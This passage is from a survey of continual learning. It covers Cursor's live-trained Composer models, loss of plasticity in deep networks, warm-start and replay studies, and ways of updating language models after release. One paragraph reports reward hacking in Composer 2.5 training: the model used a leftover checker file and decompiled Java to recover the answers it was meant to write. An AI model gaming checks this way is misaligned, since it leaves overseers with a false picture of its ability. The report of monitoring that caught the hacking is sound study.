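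Composer 1 scored 38.0% on CursorBench, Composer 1.5 scored 44.2% and Composer 2 scored 61.3%. The new releases seem to have brought much larger gains than the 2% to 3% that Cursor reported for live training, although benchmark scores and the share of edits that users keep are different measures.

When Cursor starts from a new base model, it also loses the weight changes from live training, although it can reuse the recorded interactions. Cursor therefore developed Composer through frequent small updates and occasional rebuilds.

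Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, which announces the next version, describes improvements to simulated training but does not mention live training. One improvement helps with long tasks, in which a single mistake among hundreds of actions barely affects the final reward. For example, if Composer tries to use a tool that does not exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point listing the available tools and calculates what the model would have done with the hint. Cursor then trains the model to act more like that when the hint is absent.

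Cursor also used 25 times as many artificial tasks as for Composer 2, and training on them produced new kinds of reward hacking. In some tasks, engineers had removed a feature from a program and the model had to rewrite it. In one case, the model found a leftover file from a checking tool and used it to work out part of the deleted code. In another, it reconstructed an outside library's interface from compiled Java code. Cursor found these cases with automated monitoring tools.

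In July 2026 Cursor and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released a larger model, Grok 4.5. According to Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, the training data included trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how developers worked and interacted with agents. The announcement describes a large training run on this user data before release, but does not mention updating the model during use.

The same announcement disclosed that an old copy of Cursor's code had accidentally entered Grok 4.5's training data, which gave the model an advantage on CursorBench. The contamination also matters for live training, because CursorBench was one of the tests Cursor used to decide whether a new Composer checkpoint was safe to release. A model trained on the relevant code may pass such a test even if it has become worse at unfamiliar work.

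Cursor wrote in *Grok 4.5 is now available!* that a new version of Composer was coming soon. But Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* also describes ordinary training followed by tests before release. By early November 2026, the model menu on Cursor's home page listed Grok but not Composer. At the end of that month, the editor itself became Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026).

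None of these announcements includes new results from live training, so the published evidence still consists of the results for Tab and the A/B tests of Composer 1.5. Cursor may still be using live training, since small updates to an existing model need no announcement.

Longer tasks may also make the five-hour loop harder to maintain. Jackson and colleagues wrote that most sessions were short enough that Composer got feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expected future agents to work for hours before returning to the user, which would make feedback rarer but clearer, because the user would judge a finished result. Cursor trained its later model Grok 4.7 largely on problems that take many hours. If an agent works for eight hours and new weights arrive every five, Cursor will update the model at least once before the user can judge the result. Cursor would then have to update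 less often or learn from the work of older versions.

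## Neural networks that lose the ability to learn, or forget

When Cursor moved Composer to a new base model, it gave up the weight changes that live training had made to the old one. But a deep network that keeps training from the same weights for very long can develop two problems. In catastrophic forgetting, training on new data destroys abilities the network already had. In loss of plasticity, the network gets worse at learning new things.

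For example, a headline picker that spends the autumn learning from football clicks may do badly when the next election comes, because it has forgotten what it had learned about political readers. If it has lost plasticity, it will learn less well from this week's clicks than a newly built network would, even if it has forgotten nothing about past elections.

### Two thousand pairs of pictures

*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of small tasks. In each task, a network had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 600 pictures of each kind, going through them 250 times, and was then tested on 100 other pictures of each. Before the next task, the researchers reset the network's output layer and left its other weights as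 they were.

The pairs were random, so later tasks were no harder on average. Each test covered only the current pair, so forgetting earlier pairs did not lower the score. A fall in accuracy therefore meant the network had become worse at learning.

The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, depending on the step size. An earlier version of the study, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), reports a fall from 89% to 77%, roughly doubling the error rate. With some step sizes, accuracy rose before it fell, so a short test could have made continued training look helpful.

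Few deployed systems face 2,000 unrelated tasks in a row, and Dohare and colleagues accept that a network may lose no plasticity over a small number of tasks. But they saw the same decline in a network with five hidden units whose inputs changed gradually. In another test, larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, though even the largest, with 10,000 units per layer, lost some.

Their experiment with CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, is closer to how companies retrain their models. An 18-layer network first learned five classes, then ten, and so on up to 100. At each stage it trained on pictures from every class introduced so far, so it had little opportunity to forget. The researchers compared it with a network that started from random weights at each stage and trained on the same pictures for the same number of passes.

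Up to 40 classes, the continuing network was more accurate, so its earlier training helped. It then fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower. This took only 20 rounds of training, even though the network used several standard techniques for improving accuracy on new pictures.

### A robot that stops walking

Dohare and colleagues also used PPO, a common deep reinforcement-learning method, to train a simulated robot with four legs and eight joints to move forwards efficiently. Every 2 million time steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor, so it had to learn a new way of walking.

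Standard PPO did well until the first change in friction and then got worse with each change. A version with specially tuned settings lasted longer but also declined. A version with added measures to preserve plasticity got worse at each change and then recovered. Its performance curve looks like the sawtooth of periodic retraining, but here the agent recovered each time through its own learning.

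They then kept the friction constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed in every attempt. Although the environment did not change, the robot's changing behaviour kept altering the data it learned from.

A copy of the policy frozen at 3 million steps would have kept walking, because the floor did not change. An ordinary deep-learning agent can therefore do better if engineers switch its learning off, which is the opposite of what happened with the rusting pendulum.

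### What happens inside the network

Most of these networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise. When a unit outputs zero for every input, training has no gradient with which to change its incoming weights. Researchers call such a unit dead. In a test with 800 tasks based on handwritten digits, up to 25% of the units died.

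A unit that is always on is also of little use. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling point out in *Load Balancing Neurons* (2026) that such a unit only passes on a weighted sum, so it does nothing a linear model couldn't. They measure each unit's firing rate, the share of inputs for which it is on. If on and off are treated as a yes-or-no signal, the signal carries the most information, one bit, at a firing rate of 50%, and about 0.08 bits at 1% or 99%.

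The weights also tend to grow during long training. Large weights can make the error very sensitive to some weight changes and hardly sensitive to others, so no single step size suits them all and learning slows down.

The third change Dohare and colleagues found is that the units become more alike. They measured this with the effective rank,

effective rank = exp(−sum of pₖ × log pₖ),

where pₖ is the share of the kth independent pattern in the layer's outputs. If four patterns are equally strong, the effective rank is 4. If one makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, it is about 1.2, so the layer does little more than a single unit could. That may be enough for the current task but leaves few useful features from which to learn the next one.

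Dead units, large weights and low diversity probably do not fully explain the loss of plasticity. Dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, made the loss worse but left all three measures about the same as in ordinary training. With Adam, the usual training method in deep reinforcement learning, the network had many dead units and low diversity, and it quickly lost much of its ability to learn.

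### Replacing a few units at a time

A newly initialised network has small, varied weights and few dead units. Continual backpropagation, the method Dohare and colleagues propose, keeps restoring some of that variety. It trains the network in the usual way but also tracks how much each unit contributes to the next layer:

new utility = 0.99 × old utility + 0.01 × |output| × (sum of the absolute outgoing weights).

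For example, a unit with an output of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.5 and −0.3 contributes 2 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 1.6 at that step. A dead unit contributes nothing, so its utility shrinks towards zero.

Every so often, the method replaces the unit with the lowest utility in each layer. It gives the new unit random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit adds nothing to the network's output at first. The new unit would then have the lowest utility, so the method protects it from replacement for a set number of updates while it learns something useful. Replacements are rare. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the method replaced one of the last layer's 512 units about every 200 updates.

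Rexp3 wipes its whole memory on a schedule, whereas continual backpropagation spreads the restart over time by discarding only the least useful units. It performed best of the methods tested on the pairs of pictures, and it matched the network trained from scratch on CIFAR-100. In the constant-friction test, the robot kept improving throughout. For the robot, the researchers combined the method with L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, because its results otherwise depended heavily on the settings.

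### Why a warm start can be worse than a fresh one

A team that retrains every month might prefer to start from last month's weights, which researchers call a warm start. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested this on data that did not drift. They trained one network on a random half of a set of pictures, then continued training it on the full set. They trained another on the full set from random weights. The table shows the percentage of new pictures that each network classified correctly. CIFAR-10 contains pictures of ten kinds of object, and SVHN contains pictures of house numbers.

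| Pictures and model | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18-layer network | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| CIFAR-100, 18-layer network | 41.4 | 35.0 |
| SVHN, 18-layer network | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| SVHN, three-layer network | 76.7 | 69.4 |
| CIFAR-10, linear model | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The linear model was hardly affected. The deep networks fitted the training pictures equally well with either start, so an engineer who looked only at training accuracy would have missed the difference. Even a few passes through the first half of the pictures made the final network worse.

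Ash and Adams also supplied CIFAR-10 in batches of 1,000 pictures and retrained after each batch. The warm-started network took much less time to train than one trained from scratch, but its accuracy fell further behind as more batches arrived. With other learning rates and batch sizes, some warm-started networks did catch up, but they took about as long to train as fresh ones, and their final weights were only weakly related to their starting weights.

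This favors periodic retraining from scratch, depending on the cost. In the simple sawtooth model, suppose a fresh retraining costs $20,000, a warm one costs $5,000, and the daily loss grows by $100 each day between retrainings. On the best schedule for each, fresh retraining costs $2,000 a day in total and warm retraining costs $1,000, so warm starts are worthwhile if their lower accuracy costs less than $1,000 a day. If the accuracy gap grows with each update, a team could use warm starts most of the time and occasionally retrain from scratch.

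The size of the gap is also uncertain. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation (training on altered copies of the pictures) and kept the learning rate constant during each run. Dohare and colleagues used both techniques and found that earlier training helped at first, but their continuing network also fell behind eventually.

Ash and Adams propose a compromise called shrink and perturb. Before each round of training, it changes every weight by

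new weight = λ × old weight + a small random number,

where λ is between 0 and 1. In a simple three-layer ReLU network, shrinking all the weights by half makes every output an eighth as large. The highest output stays the highest, so the network gives the same answers with less confidence. Lower values of λ generally gave better accuracy in their tests but longer training, so an engineer can choose a point between a warm start and a fresh one.

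### Keeping old data to prevent forgetting

A network can remain able to learn and still forget. The usual protection is replay, which mixes stored old examples with new ones. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) tested how much replay matters when a trained memory goes through 13 updates, each starting from the previous version. The table shows the final scores and the resources one update used compared with retraining from scratch.

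| Method | Final score | Cost of one update |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 0.350 | none |
| Updates without replay | 0.375 | not reported |
| Updates with half the old data | 0.518 | about half |
| Updates with all the old data | 0.525 | about 6% more |
| Fresh retraining | 0.464 | same |

Without replay, 13 updates brought no measurable gain over never updating. Replaying half the old data gave nearly the full benefit with half the resources of a fresh retraining. Updates with full replay scored higher than the fresh retraining, but that difference could be due to chance.

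These results favour warm starts more than Ash and Adams's do. Thirteen updates may be too few for much loss of plasticity, or this kind of memory may be less prone to it. For the first four updates, the versions with and without full replay were indistinguishable, so a team that tested only a few updates could have wrongly concluded that it did not need the old data.

Replay has limits. Hamadanian and colleagues tested four ways of storing experience, and none worked under every schedule of change. Old examples can also mislead a network if the right answers have changed.

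### Remedies with conflicting results

Several groups have since repeated the picture experiments. They agree that networks lose plasticity under ordinary training but disagree about what prevents it. Dohare and colleagues found that L2 regularisation worked on the pairs of pictures, but their CIFAR-100 network lost plasticity despite using it. *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) reports that L2 failed on the pairs and worked in most other tests. It also reports that continual backpropagation worked in every test except the growing set of CIFAR classes, where Dohare and colleagues had found that it solved the problem.

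Robine and colleagues reran both experiments, and their CIFAR-100 results support Dohare and colleagues. Continual backpropagation did about as well there as resetting the whole network before each stage. A simpler method, which pulls the weights towards their starting values, did better than both. ReDo, which resets units that have become inactive, did worse than ordinary training on CIFAR-100 but helped on the pairs.

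The results may disagree partly because the standards for success differ. *Spectral Collapse* counts a method as successful only if it beats a network that starts from scratch at each change, whereas in the experiment with pairs, Dohare and colleagues mainly looked for a decline over time. A method could hold steady and still perform worse than a fresh network. Differences in settings may explain the rest of the disagreement.

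Both newer papers propose their own remedies. *Spectral Collapse* combines L2 with a term that rewards a high effective rank, and reports that this maintained plasticity in all its tests, including the walking robot with changing friction. Robine and colleagues try to prevent units from dying instead of replacing them afterwards. They add an adjustable offset to each unit's input, and a controller raises the offset if the unit fires too rarely and lowers it if the unit fires too often.

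They report that in both picture experiments this matched or beat the methods that reset units, and that it improved a reinforcement-learning agent on Atari games. It also avoids the risk that resetting a unit will erase something the network needs later. But new methods usually do well in the papers that introduce them, so an independent comparison with equal tuning would be more convincing.

### Tuning an agent on its own future

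Researchers usually choose an algorithm's settings, such as its step size, by trying many combinations and keeping the best. In the experiment with pairs of pictures, Dohare and colleagues chose the settings for their remedies by average accuracy over all 5,000 tasks. A company cannot do this for a system it is about to deploy, because it would need data from the system's whole future.

*K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2024) suggests tuning an agent on only a small part of its lifetime. The researchers tested this with DQN, a widely used method that estimates the value of each action with a deep network. In one game, the agent moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and every 10,000 steps two parts of its input image swapped places. The agent ran for 10 million steps, but the researchers chose its settings using only the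 first 100,000, which included 10 of the roughly 1,000 swaps.

The agent did well at first, and then its performance collapsed. The same happened when it had to balance a pole on a cart, where the rules never changed. Three ways of picking the best settings failed to prevent this. Short tuning periods tended to favour large learning rates, which produce quick early progress. In the catching game, tuning on 1% of the agent's lifetime gave a learning rate of 0.001, while tuning on all of it gave 0.0001.

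Another test used SAC, a common method for controlling robots, to train a simulated four-legged robot to walk for the first half of its lifetime and run for the second. With settings chosen from 1% of the lifetime, the robot learned to walk faster than with standard settings, but its performance dropped when the task changed, and it learned almost nothing afterwards.

The team's later paper, *Position: Lifetime tuning is incompatible with continual reinforcement learning* (Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues, 2025), found that all the algorithms did equally well when researchers tuned them over the whole lifetime, so the results could not show which ones were suited to continual learning. When researchers tuned over only part of the lifetime, recent continual-learning algorithms beat the standard ones.

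This helps explain why remedies can look unnecessary in one paper and essential in another. It also weakens claims that a remedy works "indefinitely", because a team that deploys the remedy will have to choose its settings with much less information. But poor tuning does not explain loss of plasticity itself, since Dohare and colleagues tried a wide range of settings for ordinary training on the pairs of pictures and none prevented the decline.

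### A game where both freezing and learning fail

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in AgarCL, a version of the online game Agar.io. The agent controls a cell that grows by eating food pellets and smaller cells while avoiding larger ones. The cell constantly loses a little mass, and the agent's reward is the change in the cell's mass. The game never resets. If an opponent eats the agent's cell, the agent starts again with a small one, but the opponent keeps the mass it gained.

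The agent's own success changes its task. Under the game's speed formula, a cell with a mass of 1,000 moves about a fifth as fast as one with the starting mass of 25. The agent's view also zooms out as its cell grows. A way of playing that suits a small cell may therefore be useless for a large one.

In the full game, with eight computer-controlled opponents, DQN, PPO and SAC all failed to learn a good policy in 160 million frames. When Mohamed and colleagues made food more plentiful, PPO learned to play reasonably well. They froze copies of its policy after 32 million and 48 million steps. Both copies played well at first, but their performance then collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, a frozen policy did not decline in this way.

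The opponents followed fixed, hand-written rules, so they had not learned to beat the frozen agent. More likely, the game gradually reached situations that the policy handled badly, perhaps because some opponents had grown very large. A brief test of a frozen policy would not have revealed this.

Continued learning was not a reliable solution either. In the easier game with plentiful food, PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames even though the agent was still learning. When Mohamed and colleagues added shrink and perturb, ReDo or continual backpropagation, the decline did not appear. Average performance tended to be higher, but results varied widely between runs, and none of the three methods produced agents that played well. In the harder game, agents using these methods showed little sign of learning.

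Mohamed and colleagues used standard settings for these methods, so better tuning might have helped. They suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and working out which early actions led to a reward much later. If they are right, preserving plasticity isn't enough, because an agent that can still learn also needs experience that shows it what to do.

### Updating only part of the network

Engineers can avoid some of these problems by freezing most of a network and updating a small part. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that predicts when a robot's task is about to fail. The monitor keeps updating only its readout, the final step that turns the network's features into a prediction. It ranked failures better than a frozen monitor on four of five simulated test suites. On all five suites, it beat a method that detected drift and reset, by 0.024 to 0.082 in AUC.

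On recordings of real robots, it did better than a frozen monitor for every control model tested. It also beat a full reset and retraining on those recordings, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance. On the main simulated test, its gain over the frozen monitor could have been due to chance.

Factories have a similar problem when machines wear and production conditions change. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a system that estimates the properties of silicon wafers during semiconductor production. The system keeps a large shared network stable and adjusts two small adapters after each wafer. Across two real datasets, it had the best average rank among the methods compared, which included fixed and continually updated models.

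Partial updating makes sense given the earlier experiments, because the frozen part cannot forget or lose plasticity, and a simple readout has fewer ways to fail than a deep network. ByteDance's Monolith similarly updates its lists for users and items much more often than its network. But the frozen features must still be useful. If a new machine fails in a way those features don't capture, changing the readout won't help.

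Engineers can also update a whole network with a small learning rate. *Predictive Repair Management Using a Multi-Head Attention Transformer and Online Learning* (2026) trained a network on vehicle repairs from 2013 to 2020, then updated it with data from January to April 2021. Its accuracy in predicting how long repairs would take over the next four months was 34.1%, compared with 19.6% without the update. This gain came from a single update, so it provides little evidence about plasticity after many updates.

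### Separating drift from a failing learner

When a continually learning system gets worse, its score alone does not show why. *Towards Principled Continual Anomaly Detection* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing several ways of training on the same sequence of tasks. One model trains only on the newest task, another also replays old examples, a third uses all the data so far, and a separate model is trained for each task. If even the separate models do badly, the tasks may be too hard for this kind of model. If they do well but the model trained on one task after another does badly on old tasks, it has forgotten them.

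Detecting a loss of plasticity requires comparing a network that has kept learning with a fresh one trained on the same data, as Dohare and colleagues did. A frozen copy shows the effect of drift. If the frozen copy did well when new and does badly now, while a fresh network does well, the world has changed in a way the old policy cannot handle.

By these standards, the frozen policies on the rusting pendulum failed because of drift, while the warm-started networks of Ash and Adams fell behind because of how they had been trained. The robot on the changing floor had both problems. Its performance dropped at each change because the friction was new, and standard PPO failed to recover because it had lost the ability to learn. Periodic retraining from scratch can fix both problems if there is enough recent data, but more frequent updates from the same weights help only with drift.

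The agents never learned to play the full version of AgarCL well, so their low scores can be explained without drift or lost plasticity. Retraining them more often with the same methods would probably have produced another weak policy.

A news site could make these comparisons on its logged clicks every few months. If a freshly trained headline picker is clearly better than the live one, the site should replace the live picker's weights with the new one's and let it continue learning from there.

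## Language models between releases

Large language models mostly avoid forgetting and loss of plasticity in use because developers stop training them at release. Developers train each model on text from before a certain date, the knowledge cut-off, and leave its weights unchanged until they release a replacement. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, even telling a model that it did a good job doesn't change its weights. Apart from exceptions such as Cursor's frequently updated coding models, language models are therefore a very large case of train-then-fix.

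Suppose a news site uses such a model to suggest headlines. If the government changes after the cut-off, the model may put the old finance minister's name above a story about the new one. The next release will probably get the name right until the government changes again. Performance on tasks that depend on current facts therefore has the sawtooth shape across releases. If a developer releases a model once a year, six months after its cut-off, the newest information in the latest release is always between six and eighteen months old.

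### Getting worse and being overtaken

A frozen model can also look worse just because a better one exists. Suppose a model from 2024 solves 60% of a set of algebra problems and its successor from 2026 solves 90%. The old model still solves 60%, because algebra has not changed. A plot of the best available score would rise with each better release and stay flat between releases. TD-Gammon improved from one version to the next in the same way.

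A company deciding whether to switch models cares about the whole gap between old and new, but gaps in knowledge and gaps in ability have different remedies. A model of any size needs newer text to name a minister who took office after its cut-off. That text does little for its algebra, which a larger network may improve.

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, isolated the effect of age. They trained two copies of a network with 287 million weights on equal amounts of text. One copy had text only up to September 2017. The other also had text from 2018 and 2019, the period of the test articles, though not the articles themselves. They scored both by perplexity,

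perplexity = exp(average of −log(probability the model gave to the actual next word)).

A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were picking among 20 equally likely words, so lower perplexity is better.

The older model's perplexity was 6% higher than the newer model's on one collection of news, 16% higher on a larger one and 8% higher on summaries of scientific papers. The gap widened over the two years. It grew fastest for names and numbers, and faster for politics and sport than for lifestyle.

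Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a network with 60% more weights on the older text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller network's, but its performance decayed at about the same rate. By the end of 2019, the smaller network trained on recent text did better than the larger one trained on older text.

The damage also depends on whether the task requires facts stored in the weights. Models asked who held various government posts in 2019 did much worse if their training text ended years earlier. But when each question came with a news article that contained the answer, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 did exactly as well on articles from 2009 as one trained on text up to the end of 2009.

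These networks were tiny by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to current models. The experiment's design is still good because it isolates the effect of newer text. Comparing an old model with its commercial successor would mix that effect with the effect of a better network.

### Eleven years of web pages, one month at a time

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether developers could keep training an old model instead of training a new one from scratch. The study used 114 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024, and gave them to the model one at a time. Most of the results are for models with 3 billion weights.

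The continuing model trained on 110 billion tokens from the first snapshot, then on an equal number of tokens from each of the other 113. In the longer runs, which used 440 billion tokens in total, each monthly update used about 2.9 billion. Seven comparison models started from random weights. Their data cutoffs were roughly two years apart, and each trained on all the snapshots up to its cutoff. At any date, the newest of these represented a periodically retrained system. Together, the seven used 1.16 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times as many as the continuing model used in the longer runs.

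On general web data, the version that came closest to matching retraining combined two measures against forgetting. Half of each month's tokens came from the new snapshot, and the rest came equally from all earlier ones. By the end, each old month contributed only about 13 million tokens to an update. The learning rate, which controls the size of the changes to the weights, also started lower each month. Mesbahi and colleagues criticise tuning a learner on data from later in its run, which Li and colleagues avoided by choosing their settings from the first ten months alone.

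The table compares this version with one that used only new text and with the retrained series. Each figure is a model's log perplexity minus that of the model trained from scratch in July 2024, so 0.01 means a perplexity about 1% higher. Except in the second row, the figures are for tests from about the same date as the model's newest training text.

| Test | New text only | Half old text, falling learning rate | Retrained every two years |
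|---|---|---|---|
| General web, same month | −0.011 | 0.016 | 0.037 |
| General web, earlier months | 0.082 | −0.002 | −0.003 |
| Programming answers on Stack Overflow | 0.045 | 0.074 | 0.056 |
| Manuals for PyTorch | −0.002 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Answers to maths questions | 0.030 | −0.019 | −0.028 |
| Manuals for NumPy | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.008 |

On the general web, the model with replay matched the retrained series on old pages and beat it on current ones, while using 62% less compute. The model without replay did best on current pages but forgot much of what it had learned from old ones.

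On narrower subjects, the value of old text depended on how fast the subject changed. PyTorch, a programming library, came out in 2016, after much of the replayed text was written, so replay made the model worse at predicting its manuals. NumPy dates from 1995 and the answers to maths questions rarely change, so old text helped with both. Retraining from scratch still did best on NumPy and maths. It also led slightly on 22 standard tasks, averaging 50.6, compared with 49.3 for the version in the table and 50.1 for replay without the falling learning rate.

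The saving in computing is measured by comparing one long training run with seven shorter ones. By July 2024 the continuing model had been trained on 440 billion tokens, but the newest retrained model on only 220 billion. Li and colleagues also trained the continuing model on a total of 220 billion tokens. The version with replay and a falling learning rate then used less than a fifth of the retrained series' computing, but did worse than the series on both current pages (0.055 against 0.037) and old ones (0.025 against −0.003). So updating a model worked less well than training a new one from scratch on the same number of tokens, but the developer did not have to do the same early training seven times.

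The average retrained model used 57 times as many tokens as a monthly update. In the simple sawtooth model, if training were the only cost and two years were the best interval for full retraining, the best interval for updates would be √57, or about 7.5, times shorter, or just over three months. In practice, each release also needs testing, and developers put a raw text predictor through further training to turn it into an assistant. Li and colleagues studied only raw predictors, so they did not measure the cost of repeating that work after every update.

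Their experiment also provides a newer measurement of ageing. On snapshots later than its training text, the replay model's perplexity was on average 17% higher than that of the model trained in July 2024. The difference was 10% for news sites and 6% for Wikipedia pages. These averages cover gaps of up to eleven years, typically nearly four. Outdated facts may not account for all of the 17%, because the format of web pages and the mix of sites in the archive also change.

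The results also suggest that a cut-off date does not sharply mark where a model's knowledge ends. On a test focused on names in Wikipedia, models often did best on a given month's version of the test after training on web pages from several years later. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so a model's training data probably contains relatively little about the last months before its official cut-off.

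### Search, notes and long inputs

A frozen model can use new facts or examples in its input without changing its weights. This is called in-context learning, and it works for much the same reason that Loon's frozen controller could follow changing winds.

Lazaridou and colleagues measured how much an earlier mention in the same article helped the older model predict words that had become common only after its training text ended, such as "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning. The model's perplexity was 695 the first time such a word appeared in an article. It was 76 when the word had already appeared in the text still available to the model, and 2,719 when the earlier mention was too far back to be available. The words in the last group may have been harder to predict to begin with, but mentions that were no longer available clearly did not give the same help.

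That model could use about 1,600 tokens of earlier text. According to Transformer, several companies now offer models that accept one to two million tokens, and two million is about 25 novels. Such a model can process a whole article, or a whole day's articles, at once.

In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before it answers, as when ChatGPT searches the web. Some assistants also store notes about a user in a database and consult them in later conversations. Updating facts this way is often better than retraining. The news site could correct the minister's name by changing one entry, and if the correction turned out to be wrong, it could delete that entry without touching anything else. However, the model may not consult the database if its weights already supply a plausible but outdated name.

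Notes seem to work less well for skills and tastes. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) wrote in June 2025 that he had probably spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these jobs. After he rewrote several bad paragraphs of an essay and showed the model his versions, it began to make good suggestions for the next one, but that improvement disappeared when the session ended.

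Patel doubts that summaries can preserve what a model learns during a session. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, summarizes a long session so that it can continue. Patel found that it often undid an earlier improvement because the summary had left out the reason for it. He compares relying on summaries to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once, sending the student away after the first mistake, and giving the next student written instructions. He argues that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

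This is one person's experience with mid-2025 models, and it is stronger evidence against short summaries than against notes in general, since a longer summary might have kept the reason for the improvement. The saxophone example is harder to answer, because a description of good playing leaves out most of what a player learns by practising. But it fits language models less well, because a model trained on a lot of good writing may need only a few hints about one editor's taste.

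In a reply to Patel's essay, Ryan Greenblatt says he thinks ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) with a little reinforcement learning would probably solve these podcasting problems, but users lack an easy way to do it. If he is right, Patel's examples show a gap in current products more than a limit of the technology.

People also disagree about whether a model that takes notes is learning. Transformer describes learning as updating weights and compares a model with stored notes to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. Under Abel and colleagues' definition, the answer depends on which policies count as the basis, as it did for the headline picker with a running count of clicks. A more useful test for a news site would be whether an assistant makes fewer mistakes in its sixth month than in its first, by whatever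 mechanism.

Some designs fall between notes and retraining. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. A company can use it to adapt a model to its work, but according to Transformer, such a small addition probably can't support large changes in skill. Google's Titans design has a small memory module that changes its own weights whenever the input is surprising, while the main network stays frozen.

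### Updating the weights on new text

The simplest way to let a language model learn while in use is to train it briefly on each document as it arrives. Lazaridou and colleagues tried this with the older of their two models. On the two news collections, the training closed about a fifth of the gap between that model and the one trained on recent text. Perplexity on the newly common words fell from 110 to 66. Updating only 198,000 of the model's 287 million weights worked nearly as well as updating them all.

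On scientific summaries, the updated model overtook the model trained on recent text. The comparison favors the updated model, because the other model stayed frozen during the test. Some of the gain may have come from tracking the topics scientists were writing about that week, as in the black-and-white world of Sutton and colleagues. The updates also made the model forget older text, and they slowed its decay on news but did not stop it.

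A model can get better at predicting new text without getting much better at answering questions about it. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, asked a model with 7 billion weights questions about short passages, without showing it the passages during the test. Training on the relevant passage raised its accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%.

SEAL, a method from Zweiger and colleagues, has the model read a passage and write a list of statements that follow from it, called a self-edit. SEAL then trains the model on these statements using LoRA.

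The model first learns which statements are worth writing, through reinforcement learning. For each of 50 passages, it wrote five self-edits. Software trained separate copies of the model on each self-edit and tested the copies on questions about the passage. It then trained the original model to write more like the self-edit whose copies had scored best. After two such rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested the method on 200 new passages. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly when the model learned each passage separately from the same starting weights, and when it learned all 200 in a single training run.

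| Training text | One passage | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and self-edits before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training the model to write self-edits clearly helped. For single passages, SEAL's lead over statements written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 974 questions. The lead was larger with 200 passages.

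In a second experiment, a model with a billion weights had to solve visual puzzles from a few examples. Here a self-edit specified how to train on the examples, such as whether to add rotated copies and what learning rate to use. Reinforcement learning raised the share of self-edits that led to a correct answer from 20% to 72.5%. The model solved none of the puzzles when it was shown the examples without being trained on them. But Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that were solvable with the right training settings, and settings chosen by people solved all of them. The result shows that a model can learn to choose sensible settings, but not that it can solve puzzles for which people know of no settings that work.

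Forgetting remained a problem when SEAL learned eight passages one after another, and its scores on the earlier ones gradually fell, although they did not collapse. Learning 200 passages in one run worked much better because the model trained on all of them together. A company that used SEAL might therefore do better to collect new documents and train on them weekly than to update the model after each one.

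SEAL also requires a lot of computation. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, and a round of 750 tests took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could use when they were in its input, so a search tool that found the right passage would often require less computation. Changing the weights makes more sense when the relevant material is too long for the input or hard to find by searching.

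In SEAL, the model has only narrow control over its own learning. Each new passage triggers an update whether or not one is needed. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program, including one that gathers data or changes the software around the model. SEAL limits self-edits to training text and some settings, which a fixed procedure then applies. The model therefore cannot choose to store a note instead when that would work better. During reinforcement learning, SEAL also needs questions and answers for every passage, which most documents in a deployment lack.

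### How hard is continual learning?

Researchers and commentators disagree about whether language models need a better way to learn during use and how soon they will have one. In his June 2025 essay, Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He argued that if progress stopped that day, AI would replace less than a quarter of white-collar employment, because models could not build up experience in a job as employees do. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person.

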